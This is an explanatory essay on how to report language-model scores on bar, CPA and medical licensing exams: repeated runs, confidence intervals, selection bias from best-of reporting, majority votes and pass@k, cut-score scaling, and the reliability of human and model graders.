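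Repeated runs help more with comparisons between models than with single scores. Pairing removes much of the question-sampling error, so run-to-run variation makes up a larger share of the remaining error. For a 164-question test on which models score about 50%, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

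Comparing models problem by problem doesn't always show which one is better. Zhou and colleagues compared 16 models this way and still could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard.

The same reasoning applies when comparing two prompts. Martínez's 95% intervals for GPT-4 with the bare and the tailored bar exam prompts almost exactly match those calculated by treating the 1,000 answers in five runs as independent, so they are too narrow for new questions. His conclusion probably still holds after correcting for this. If GPT-4 had answered each question the same way in all five runs, and each prompt had been tested on different questions, the 8.6-point gap would have a standard error of 4.3 points and be barely significant. Both prompts were tested on the same exam, so the true standard error is very likely smaller.

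### Small exams and scores near 100%

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. It fails on short exams and at very high scores. A model that gets 49 of 50 questions right has an interval of 94% to 102%, and one that gets all 50 right has an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated exams, where they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and shorter exams did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a correct rate s and z = 1.96 is:

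[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 49 out of 50, this gives 89.5% to 99.6%. When every answer is correct, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84).

| Questions, all answered correctly | Lower limit of the Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 83.9% |
| 100 | 96.3% |
| 200 | 98.1% |
| 660 | 99.4% |

Here n is the number of different questions. Five perfect runs of a 100-question exam are weaker evidence of accuracy on new questions than one perfect run of 500 different questions, because the model may answer those 100 correctly but miss others.

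The Wilson interval applies to one model at a time. To compare two models on the same short exam, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing of their answers, because the standard paired interval is also too narrow on small samples.

When one model has a perfect score, every question that separates it from another model must favour it. OpenEvidence's Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 missed two. If the models were equally good, each of those two questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and one or the other would win both half the time, so the lead is no evidence that Darwin is better. GPT-5.6 Sol missed six, and a six-to-nil result would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would normally count as significant, although a few faulty answer keys could also produce it.

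### How many runs to buy

Three runs of the whole exam are a good start and make the calculation simple. The share of questions that the model got right in some runs but not in others, divided by three, is an unbiased estimate of the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. Subtracting this estimate from m(1 − m), where m is the average correct rate, gives the approximate variance of p across questions.

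Suppose a model averages 80% on 200 questions and gets mixed results on 30 (15%) of them. The mean of p(1 − p) is then about 0.05. Since m(1 − m) is 0.16, the variance across questions is about 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11.

| Runs | Standard error for the same questions | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |
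| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

For a claim about new questions, Miller advises running until the mean of p(1 − p)/K is much smaller than the variance across questions. If "much smaller" means at most a tenth, the number of runs needed is ten times the mean of p(1 − p) divided by the variance of p, rounded up. Any number of additional runs would narrow the interval by less than 5%. The rule gives five runs for this example, two for the rough estimates for GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, and 20 for Miller's evenly spread example.

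After that, the money should be spent on more questions. Adding a second 200-question form and running each form three times would lower the standard error for new questions to 1.8 points. Repeating the first form alone could not lower it that far, however many runs were added. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend a pilot of two or three runs, with the rest of the budget spent on new problems.

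Good exam questions are expensive, however, and replies are often cheap. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs when a researcher has to pay for both:

K = √[(mean of p(1 − p) / variance of p) × (cost of a question / cost of a reply)]

On their data, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a question costs about 3.5 times as much as a reply, and five runs are best when it costs 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. If a question cost 880 times as much as a reply, about 16 runs would be best, but staying at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

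More runs than this are worthwhile for claims about the exam form itself and for close comparisons between models. For the exam form, every additional run helps, and ten runs in the example reduce the standard error to half a point. For comparisons, Miller gives a case in which two models answer the same 198 questions, and going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. These calculations all apply to the average over runs. The highest run needs separate treatment because selecting it biases the score upward.

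## Separating the best run from the average and reporting the range

A sweep produces many scores, and researchers usually quote only one or two of them. In the CPA study, GPT-3.5 averaged 55.1% across the sweep, but the figure in the abstract is 57.6%. That gap is only about five of the 208 questions. It could be much larger on a shorter exam or with more settings to choose from. Even five questions can turn a fail into a pass for a model near the pass mark.

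### The 180 runs of the CPA questions

Bommarito and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times at each of 60 settings, which combined ten prompts, three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1) and two values of best-of. The best-of value made no significant difference.

| Score | Correct rate | Questions out of 208 | Runs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported | 57.6% | about 120 | probably 6 |
| Highest average for one prompt | 56.9% | about 118 | 18 |
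| Average of the whole sweep | 55.1% | about 115 | 180 |
| Lowest average for one prompt | 51.1% | about 106 | 18 |
| Lowest reported | 50.0% | 104 | probably 6 |

Bommarito and colleagues report 57.6% as the score of their best run and attribute it to prompt number 16 at a temperature of zero. No single run can have that score, because 119 correct answers give 57.2% and 120 give 57.7%.

The "best run" is almost certainly the average of the six runs for one prompt at one temperature. GPT-3.5 got 57.1% of the 54 auditing questions right, which is also impossible in one run, since 30 correct answers make 55.6% and 31 make 57.4%. Six runs would give 324 auditing answers, and 185 correct out of 324 is 57.1%. The scores for the other three sections fit six runs as well, and all four sections together come to 719 correct answers out of 1,248, or 57.6%. Each prompt had exactly six runs at each temperature,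 three with each best-of value. The "worst run" of 50.0% is probably the same kind of average.

This makes the headline figure more reliable than its label implies, because it doesn't depend on one lucky run. It also means that the individual scores probably span a wider range than 50.0% to 57.6%.

The abstract accurately describes the 57.6% as the score "for best prompt and parameters", but leaves out the average. It also compares two generations of the model, with scores "rising from 30%" for an earlier version of GPT-3 to 57% for GPT-3.5. The 30% is the earlier model's average over a selection of prompts, while the 57% is GPT-3.5's best score. A table in the paper gives averages of 29.9% and 55.1%, so the average gain was about 25 points rather than 27. The two-point difference hardly matters for models that far apart, but it would matter a lot when comparing models only three points apart.

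### Why the highest score is too high

If sixteen people each toss a fair coin 100 times, the person with the most heads will probably have about 59. Someone who heard only that result might think the coin was biased. Reporting only the highest of many exam scores misleads readers in the same way, which statisticians call selection bias.

The highest score's lead over the average depends on how many scores there are and how much they vary by chance. When all the settings are equally good and the scores follow a bell curve, its expected lead is a fixed number of standard deviations for a given number of scores. The last two columns of this table apply this to the earlier example of a model that averages 80% on 200 questions. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points for one run and 0.7 points for the average of five.

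| Equally good settings | Expected lead of the highest, in standard deviations | Lead with one run each | Lead with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

The best score's lead over the average grows fastest over the first few settings. With one run each, going from two settings to sixteen adds almost two points to that lead, and going from sixteen to a hundred adds just over one more. A researcher who tries five prompts once each and reports the best score already gains about two points by chance.

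In the bar exam sweep by Bommarito and Katz, the average scores for the 16 combinations of settings have a mean of 50.0% and a standard deviation of 0.70 points. If all the combinations were equally good, the highest average should be about 1.77 × 0.70, or 1.2 points, above the mean. The highest was 51.2%, which is 1.2 points above, so that score doesn't suggest that its combination of settings was better than the rest.

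The match doesn't prove that the lead was luck, because the highest average would also be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean if the settings really differed and their true averages followed a bell curve. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how much of the 0.70 comes from chance, and the best evidence is the spread between repeated runs of one setting. The averages of the four combinations at a temperature of zero should have been identical, but they had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. They should be somewhat noisier than the other averages because they rest on only one or two runs each instead of three, but chance probably explains a good part of the 0.70.

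A researcher who knows that share can correct the highest score:

expected lead on a repeat = observed lead × (variance from real differences / total variance)

If half the variance were due to chance, a repeat of the best bar exam setting should score about 50.6%, or 0.6 points above the mean instead of 1.2. If all of it were due to chance, the repeat should score the mean, 50.0%.

In the CPA sweep, by contrast, some prompts did work better than others on the questions tested. The highest and lowest prompt averages were 5.8 points apart, and each average covers 18 runs, or 3,744 answers. Even if every answer had been a coin toss, each average would have had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, and the best and worst of ten equally good prompts would typically have been about 2.5 points apart. The sweep is better evidence that one prompt was poor than that another was excellent, because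 the lowest prompt was 4.0 points below the overall average and the highest only 1.8 above it. Bommarito and colleagues also say that most prompts clustered near 55%.

A prompt's real advantage on these 208 questions may also shrink on another 208. Bommarito and colleagues found that giving the model a role, or asking it to justify its answer, sometimes raised the score on one section of the exam and lowered it on another. The best-scoring prompt therefore wins partly because it suits the questions in the set, and running the same questions more times can't correct for this.

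### Tuning on one exam and scoring on another

The usual remedy is a held-out exam, a form that researchers set aside while they adjust the method and use only for the final score. OpenAI did this for most of the multiple-choice exams in the GPT-4 report. Its researchers obtained two forms of each exam, worked on the method with one, and then ran the other once. The second form played no part in choosing the prompt, so the final score has no selection bias, however many prompts they tried.

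They made several exceptions. They had no second form for the biology olympiad or the medical self-assessment questions, so they ran those once with the method that had worked best on a high-school biology exam. This also avoids selection bias, though a method tuned on school biology may not be the best for clinical questions. They didn't tune the written answers, because human marking took too long, and ran each one once with a simple prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The two mathematics competitions they reran after the bug fix were also exceptions.

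This scheme didn't cover the bar exam. GPT-4's multiple-choice score came from a sweep on a single exam form, but Martínez's 50 repeat runs averaged almost the same score, so choosing the best result can't have inflated it by much.

OpenAI ran each version of an exam only once, so its results don't measure run-to-run variation. The model wrote its explanations at a temperature of 0.3, so a second run would have given somewhat different scores. The scores with and without images suggest how large the differences might be. GPT-4 scored 36 out of 60 on a chemistry olympiad paper when it could see the images and 38 when it couldn't. On a mathematics competition, it scored 30 out of 150 with images and 36 without. Images are unlikely to have made the model worse, so these differences probably come from chance or, for the chemistry paper, from a difference in how the software extracted the answers.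 Confirming this would take repeated runs of each version.

Researchers can avoid this drawback without giving up the held-out exam. The rule against a second run is meant to stop them from changing the method after seeing the score. Once they have fixed the method, they can run the held-out exam five times and report the average of all five runs without selection bias. Dropping a run because it looks odd would bring the bias back. Revising the prompt after a disappointing result would too, because it would turn the held-out exam into another tuning exam.

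A second form of a licensing exam can be hard to find. If only one exists, researchers can split it. With the 208 CPA questions, they could divide each section in half, find the best of the ten prompts on the first half, and score that prompt on the second. They could then swap the halves and average the two results. Each question is scored once, using a prompt chosen without that question. Because the best prompt may differ between the halves, the average measures the procedure of choosing the best of ten prompts on half an exam, rather than a single prompt.

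People can carry information from one exam form to the other even when the software keeps the forms separate. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, warn that researchers who know the test questions may unintentionally write prompts that favour those questions. They recommend that papers state whether the prompt writers had seen the test. For example, someone who has noticed that the held-out form is full of tax questions could easily tell the model to act as a tax professional, which was one of the roles in the CPA sweep.

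### When the best setting is worth reporting

It is reasonable for a paper to report a model's best setting if it labels it as one. If a model scores 57.6% with one prompt and 51.1% with a poorer one, the lower score understates what the model knows. For some purposes, people need the upper end of the range. An exam board assessing whether candidates could cheat with a model should assume that some of them will find a good prompt. A company planning to build a product around one prompt has little use for the average over nine others.

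The average depends on which settings the researchers happened to include. Without its lowest-scoring prompt, the CPA sweep would have averaged about 55.5% instead of 55.1%. Adding three more low-scoring prompts would have lowered the average without any change in the model. The problem is worse with reasoning effort, because an average over low, medium and high effort describes a mixture that nobody uses.

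The most useful main result is the average of several runs at one setting that the researchers chose in advance, reported alongside the results from the other settings. Researchers who also want to report the best setting should run it again, ideally on new questions, and give the new score. If the new run confirms the result, it supports the claim that the model can reach that score, but not that a typical user would get it.

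None of this justifies reporting the best of several identical runs. Other people can copy a prompt, but they can't copy a lucky run.

### Majority votes, councils and second chances

Some scores are high because they measure something other than one model giving one answer. This can raise a score by much more than the gap between the best setting and the average.

Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, tested a "council" of five copies of GPT-4 on 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. They had removed another 51 questions that contained images or tables. All five copies used a temperature of 1, so they often disagreed. The process for each question was:

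1. Each copy answers the question separately.
2. If all five agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a further copy summarises their reasoning and writes a question about the point in dispute.
4. The five copies read the summary and answer again, and the process repeats until they agree.

One can calculate several quite different scores from the same replies. The middle column shows what pure guessing would score on four-option questions.

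| What counts as correct | Guessing | GPT-4 on the 325 questions |
|---|---|---|
| All five first answers are right | 0.1% | 78.2% (254) |
| The most common first answer is right | 25% | 91.7% (298) |
| The answer after discussion is right | – | 94.8% (308) |
| At least one first answer is right | 76.3% | 96.9% (315) |

These counts imply that a single copy answering once would average between 87% and 91%. That agrees with an earlier study that Shaikh and colleagues cite, in which GPT-4 scored 86% to 90% on the three Steps with the same practice questions. Depending on how one defines the score, one could report anything from 78% to 97% for the same model on the same exam.

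A majority vote is a legitimate system because it needs no answer key. It raises the score on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it on the others. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least two of three answers are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A 60% chance of being right therefore rises to 65%, and a 40% chance falls to 35%. On a whole exam the gains usually outweigh the losses, since most models are right more often than not.

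The council is also a legitimate system, but its score isn't GPT-4's score. Discussion added ten correct answers to the majority vote according to one of the paper's tables, and a net eight according to another. Either way, voting alone could have produced most of the gain over a single copy. The council never reached the right answer to a question that all five copies had initially got wrong, so the most it could have scored was the 315 in the last row of the table. It also cost at least five times as much as a single answer. Questions that needed discussion took 2.4 to 4.1 rounds on average, depending on the Step. Shaikh and colleagues compare the council with single copies of GPT-4 in other studies, but those studies used other prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

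The last row of the table, often called any-of-k or pass@k, is the most likely to mislead. It counts a question as correct if any of k answers is right. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. With five tries, a question that a model gets right only 40% of the time counts as correct 92% of the time. Random guessing on a four-option exam would score 76% with five tries, which would look like a pass on many such exams. The measure makes sense for computer programs because software can test them until one works, but picking out the right answer on an exam requires already knowing it.

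Some medical research uses the same measure. Park and colleagues quote a study of X-rays and scans in which researchers asked models for three possible diagnoses, five times over, and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among them after the five repetitions. This appears to give a model up to fifteen guesses per case.

Top-two accuracy also gives credit when the model's second choice is right. In the CPA study, GPT-3.5's first or second choice was right 82.1% of the time at the best setting, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract also reports this figure, which is easy to mistake for a near-passing grade, although exam candidates can give only one answer. When GPT-3.5's first choice was wrong, which happened on 42.4% of the answers, its second choice was right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a guess among the three remaining options. So the model could often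 rule out bad options even when it missed the best one. After a wrong first choice, its second was right 64% of the time on financial accounting but only 48% on tax and business law.

### A template for the results

A sweep contains two kinds of variation, and a paper should report them separately. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (2025), on language models in medical diagnosis, defines repeatability as agreement under identical conditions and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions specified in advance. In the CPA sweep, the three runs of each setting measure repeatability, while the differences between prompts and temperatures give evidence about reproducibility. A single range such as "50.0% to 57.6%" mixes the two, so a reader can't tell whether the model's scores vary between identical runs or one of the prompts was bad.

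A range also grows with the number of runs. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. A model will therefore seem less consistent in a study with a hundred runs than in a study with three. Reporting the standard deviation and the number of runs beside the range solves this.

Here is a template, filled in with the figures from the CPA study.

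| Item | CPA study |
|---|---|
| Claim that the test should support | GPT-3.5's knowledge at the two lower skill levels, not whether it would pass |
| Model and access | text-davinci-003, through OpenAI's API |
| Questions | 208, four options each, written for the study, no calculation |
| Settings tried | 60 (10 prompts × 3 temperatures × 2 best-of values) |
| Runs | 3 per setting, 180 in all |
| Setting chosen in advance | None |
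| Average | 55.1% over all runs |
| Standard error for new questions | At most 3.4 points |
| Averages by prompt | 51.1% to 56.9% |
| Averages by prompt and temperature | 50.0% to 57.6% |
| Standard deviation between identical runs | Not given, though others could calculate it from the published replies |
| Best setting | 57.6%, prompt 16 at a temperature of zero, chosen after seeing the scores |
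| Score on a held-out exam | None |
| Other measures | First or second choice correct: 82.1% at the best setting (guessing: 50%) |

The standard error for a single run is √(0.551 × 0.449 / 208), or about 3.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.5-point gap between the average and the best setting. Repeated runs would lower it only a little if GPT-3.5 was as consistent here as on the bar exam. For estimating how GPT-3.5 would do on other questions of this kind, the choice of questions therefore matters more than whether the abstract reports the average or the best setting.

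An abstract could report the results in two sentences: "GPT-3.5 answered 55.1% of 208 questions correctly on average over 180 runs, and the averages for ten prompts ranged from 51.1% to 56.9%. The best combination of prompt and temperature, which we chose afterwards using results on the same questions, averaged 57.6%."

### How the template compares with published standards

The closest published standard is MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare, which Park and colleagues updated in 2025. To account for stochasticity, or randomness in the output, researchers who follow it should report the temperature, the number of attempts, and an analysis of how consistent the answers were. They should also explain how they combined several answers and why, for example by averaging, majority vote, or "at least one correct answer across attempts", so they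 can't present an any-of-five score as an ordinary one.

Researchers using the checklist are also asked to report how many rounds of prompt revision they did and whether they used any test questions to develop the prompt, and are encouraged to describe the prompts that failed. The CPA study came out before the first version of the checklist but meets much of it, because Bommarito and colleagues logged every prompt and reply and published their questions and code. Under the checklist, they would have to disclose that they used the same 208 questions to choose the best prompt and to score it.

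Unlike the checklist, the template includes an average beside any best setting and an error estimate that allows for new questions. Researchers can use both, because the checklist asks for details that the template leaves out, such as the date when the model's training data ends and whether each question went to the model in a separate request.

Park and colleagues describe TRIPOD-LLM and CHART as broader, covering a whole paper from title to conclusions, with less on how researchers select and use the model. TRIPOD-LLM extends an older guideline for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, so licensing exams are not its main subject. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) is a newer checklist, published in February 2026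 and based on an international consensus of experts.

All four are for medicine, so researchers who test models on bar or accounting exams have no checklist of their own. The closest substitute is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models in any field. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026, with comments due by March 31. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The first row of the template matches the first part, because which score should come first depends on what the test was for. A best practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, refers readers to AI 800-2 for testing agents and does not cover how to interpret results.

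### How many studies report their repeats

*Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 159 studies published between November 2022 and June 2024, all in journals in the top tenth of their specialty. Of these, 134 (84%) didn't report how many times they asked each question. One reported a single attempt, and only 20 of the other 158 analysed how consistent the answers were. Only 21 of the 159 said whether any of the test questions had also been used to train the model or develop the prompt.

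*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 56 (23%) reported the number of attempts. Researchers repeated their questions in 51 of those 56 studies, and in 42 they explained how they combined the answers. About one study in six therefore reported both the number of attempts and the method of combining answers.

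| | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 159, all medical fields | 246, radiology |
| Published | November 2022 to June 2024 | November 2022 to December 2024 |
| Reported the number of attempts | 16% | 23% |
| Gave the full prompt | 49% | 41% |

When a paper omits the number of attempts, readers can't tell a single run from the best of ten, which would be expected to score about one and a half standard deviations higher. The omission doesn't mean that the researchers picked their best run, since many of them probably asked each question once and didn't think to say so.

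Suh and colleagues also looked for improvement after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024 and found none. The share of studies that gave the number of attempts fell from 27% to 18%, which could be due to chance, and the share with full prompts fell from 52% to 30%, which is unlikely to be. This is weak evidence that checklists don't work, because the later group covers only five months. Many of those papers must have been finished before TRIPOD-LLM was available, let alone MI-CLEAR-LLM, which came out in September. Chong Hyun Suh worked on both audits and on the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Neither audit covers law or accounting.

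Single runs are still common in 2026. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, published in July, gave each case to each model once, in February, to imitate a doctor who asks once. The paper acknowledges that repeated runs might have changed the ranking of the models. The researchers could no longer check this when they revised the paper, because the companies might have updated their models since February.

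## Turning correct answers into a pass or a fail

To tell whether a model passed, researchers need to know its correct rate, how many correct answers the examiners would have required on that exam form, and whether a good result on one part of the exam can make up for a bad result on another.

### How examiners set a cut score

Examiners usually start setting a passing standard by asking practitioners what performance is good enough. When the CPA exam changed in 2011, AICPA recruited licensed accountants who had recently supervised new ones, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How the CPA Exam Is Scored* (2011). The recruits reviewed the questions and candidates' results on them, then judged what performance was good enough to protect the public. AICPA's Board of Examiners used these judgements as a guide when it chose a passing standard for each section, and then assigned the number 75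 to each standard.

The 75 is only a label, and candidates can't work out their score by counting correct answers. AICPA uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that takes account of each question's difficulty, how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and how easily someone could guess the answer. In the standard formula with these three statistics, a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability:

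c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates candidates, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If a = 1 and c = 0.25, a candidate with an ability of 0 should get 62.5% of the questions right when their difficulty is 0, but only 45% when it is 1. If the board set the passing standard at this ability, a score of 75 would correspond to either percentage, depending on which set of questions the candidate answered.

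NCBE adjusts scores on the bar exam's multiple-choice part for difficulty through a procedure called equating, which relies on repeating some questions from earlier forms, as its testing staff explained in The Bar Examiner in winter 2017–2018. Suppose this year's candidates and last year's both get 70% of the repeated questions right, so the two groups are about equally able. If this year's group gets 64% of the remaining questions right and last year's got 68%, the new form is harder, and NCBE gives the same scaled score for fewer correct answers.

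Essays can't be equated, because an exam has only a few and candidates would remember any that came back. But essay questions also vary in difficulty, and some graders are stricter than others, as the State Bar of California's *Scaling Explained* points out. Most jurisdictions therefore tie the written scores to the multiple-choice scores of the same group of candidates, using a formula that Albanese (2014), in *The Testing Column*, sets out:

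scaled written score = MBE mean + (written score − written mean) × (MBE standard deviation / written standard deviation)

In Albanese's example, the written scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 9, while the MBE scores have a mean of 139.2 and a standard deviation of 15. A candidate with a written score of 79, one standard deviation above the mean, would get a scaled score of 154.2. If every grader became more generous, the written mean would rise too, and the scaled scores would stay the same. This scaling works only when the same graders mark a whole group of candidates, so it doesn't work for a model that takes the exam alone.

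### Passing overall and passing every part

The Uniform Bar Examination adds the scores from its parts together, so a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. NCBE's testing staff give the example of a candidate who scores 140 on multiple choice and 130 on the written part. With equal weights, the candidate averages 135 and passes where the cut score is 135. If the written part counted for 60%, the average would be 134 and the candidate would fail.

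On the CPA exam, a high score in one section can't make up for a failing score in another. A candidate with 90, 88, 85 and 70 averages 83 but still has to retake the last section. Within a section, multiple-choice questions and simulations can offset each other to some extent. According to AICPA & CIMA, each counts for half the score, except in one elective section, where multiple choice counts for 60%. In 2011, when multiple choice made up 60% of the auditing, financial accounting and regulation sections, AICPA staff wrote that nobody could pass those three on multiple choice alone. So even a perfect multiple-choice score can't show that a model would pass the CPA exam.

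Other exams combine the two rules. A South Korean exam for energy managers requires at least 40 points in every subject and an average of at least 60. In *Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams*, GPT-4o met both conditions on all five attempts. Its overall scores ranged from 78 to 83, and it averaged 68 in its weakest subject.

In *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, whether GPT-4 passed Japan's 2023 exam depended on which questions were counted. The exam required at least 80.0% on essential questions and 74.6% on the rest. GPT-4 scored 82.7% and 77.2% on the 262 questions without images, which met both minimums. On all 395 scored questions, given only the text, it scored 78.5% and 73.2% and missed both.

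### How GPT-4 reached 297 points

Katz and colleagues tried to follow the bar exam's own rules when they tested GPT-4. They used an official multiple-choice practice exam and the six essay questions and two performance tests from July 2022. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 61.1% in civil procedure to 88.1% in contracts. It did better than the average student in five of the seven subjects.

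The average of 75.7% is about 151 correct answers out of 200. Martínez converted such counts into scaled scores by multiplying them by 190/200 and looking up the results in a conversion chart based on NCBE data. The multiplication is needed because only 190 of the 200 questions counted until 2017, when NCBE reduced the number to 175. The first and third rows of this table come from Katz and colleagues, and the other two come from Martínez's test of different prompts.

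| Model | Correct rate | Correct answers out of 200 | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 49.2% | 98 | 116 |
| GPT-4, bare prompt | 70.9% | 142 | 150 |
| GPT-4, average in the bar study | 75.7% | 151 | 157 |
| GPT-4, tailored prompt | 79.5% | 159 | 164 |

In this range, each extra correct answer adds about 0.8 scaled points. The practice exam doesn't exactly match any form that candidates took, so the scaled scores are estimates.

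For the written parts, Katz and colleagues split each task into its subquestions and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time, which produced more detailed answers. On the essay about expert testimony, GPT-4 named all four requirements of the relevant federal rule. ChatGPT missed one and discussed a rule that the question hadn't asked about. In a performance test about annulling a marriage, GPT-4 correctly identified which of two fictional states' laws applied, while ChatGPT chose the wrong state.

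GPT-4 gave a wrong answer about when federal courts can hear a case between citizens of different states, and it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult rule of property law. Its essay grades ranged from 3.5 out of 6 for civil procedure to 5.0 for evidence and averaged 4.2. The performance tests received 4.2 and 4.1, and their reported average is also 4.2 after rounding. Most jurisdictions that use this scale generally treat 4 as a pass.

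| Part of the exam | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance tests | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

GPT-4's total is above Arizona's cut score of 273, the highest in the country at the time. OpenAI reported a total of 298, which is what the best prompt would have given, according to a footnote in the study's preprint. Illinois Tech announced that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", but that is the share of questions it answered correctly in the multiple-choice half.

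The written points match a simple proportion, since 4.2/6 of 120 is 84 and 4.2/6 of 80 is 56. In a real sitting, NCBE would have scaled the grades to the other candidates' results. The two written parts add up to 140 out of 200, which is close to the mean in Albanese's example, so the proportion in effect treats GPT-4's writing as average. GPT-4 deserved more than 140 points if the same graders would have given typical candidates less than 4.2, and fewer if they would have given them more. The study reports no grades for human answers, so nobody can tell which.

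### The dispute over the essay grades

Two of the study's authors, a law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, graded the written answers together. Martínez objects that their method differed from official grading in several ways.

NCBE gives graders a detailed sheet for each question, listing the issues it raises and the analysis its drafters intended. Katz and colleagues report no such rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that real candidates wrote and Maryland's bar examiners published. The examiners say these are not average passing answers and not necessarily perfect ones, and their grades are not public. An answer about as good as one of them could therefore deserve a 4 or a 6.

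The two graders, who also wrote the paper, were legal experts but reported no training in grading bar exams. Official graders first mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare their grades until they agree on what a 3 or a 5 looks like. The two graders here knew they were grading a model's answers. They also asked other lawyers to check some of the answers. The preprint calls these "blinded samples", but the published version calls them "selected samples", so it is unclear whether the outside lawyers knew they were reading a model's answers.

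In the published version, which cites Martínez's paper, Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce NCBE's process. They reply that they debated each grade and aimed to be somewhat conservative, and that the outside lawyers' assessments matched or exceeded their own. They also posted all the answers and grades online, which is valuable because anyone with a rubric can regrade the answers. But two people who agree on a grade after discussing it provide less evidence than two who reach it separately.

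Martínez accepts that these flaws probably don't change the main result. GPT-4's score of 298 is 28 points above the most common cut score, 270. He writes that the essay grades would have to be "wildly inaccurate" for GPT-4 to have failed. The arithmetic supports him. GPT-4 earned 157 points from multiple choice, so it needed 113 from the written parts to reach 270. By simple proportion, that is an average grade of about 3.4, so the graders would have had to be too generous by an average of 0.8 points per answer. Under official scaling with Albanese's figures, 113 is 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so GPT-4 would have failed only if its writing ranked in roughly the bottom 4% of candidates.

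GPT-4's pass is therefore much more certain than its exact score of 297. Claims about its rank among candidates are less reliable, because a few points on the essays can move a candidate past many others.

### Language models as graders

Researchers can now ask a language model to grade written answers, which is cheaper than hiring lawyers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models as graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured how closely the models' rankings of answers matched those of human markers, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

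The models did well at marking 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, most of them worth only one or two marks. Their marks correlated with the human marks at 0.82 to 0.89 when the prompt included the official solution. But they relied too heavily on that solution. When the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong one, the average error of the five models' combined mark rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%. A model that grades bar essays from a faulty rubric could make the same mistake.

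Essays were much harder to grade. The researchers used 55 scripts of five short physics essays each, and the models' rankings had almost no relation to the human rankings. But the five experienced human markers also barely agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.05, so the result is weak evidence that the models judge essays worse than people do. The study does show that a model can appear to grade well when it doesn't. After seeing essays with their human marks as examples, the models gave an average of 64.0 out of 100, close to the human average of 66.3, and their typical error fell to between 3 and 6 marks, but their rankings didn't improve. A grader who gave every essay 65 would also look accurate on both measures.

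Without those examples, the models' average was 52.4, about 14 marks below the human average. That gap equals 0.8 points on the bar exam's six-point scale, and grades lower by that amount would have made GPT-4 fail at a cut score of 270. Model graders can also be too generous, as Lasik and colleagues found on Polish medical questions. The choice of grader could therefore decide whether a model near the cut score passes.

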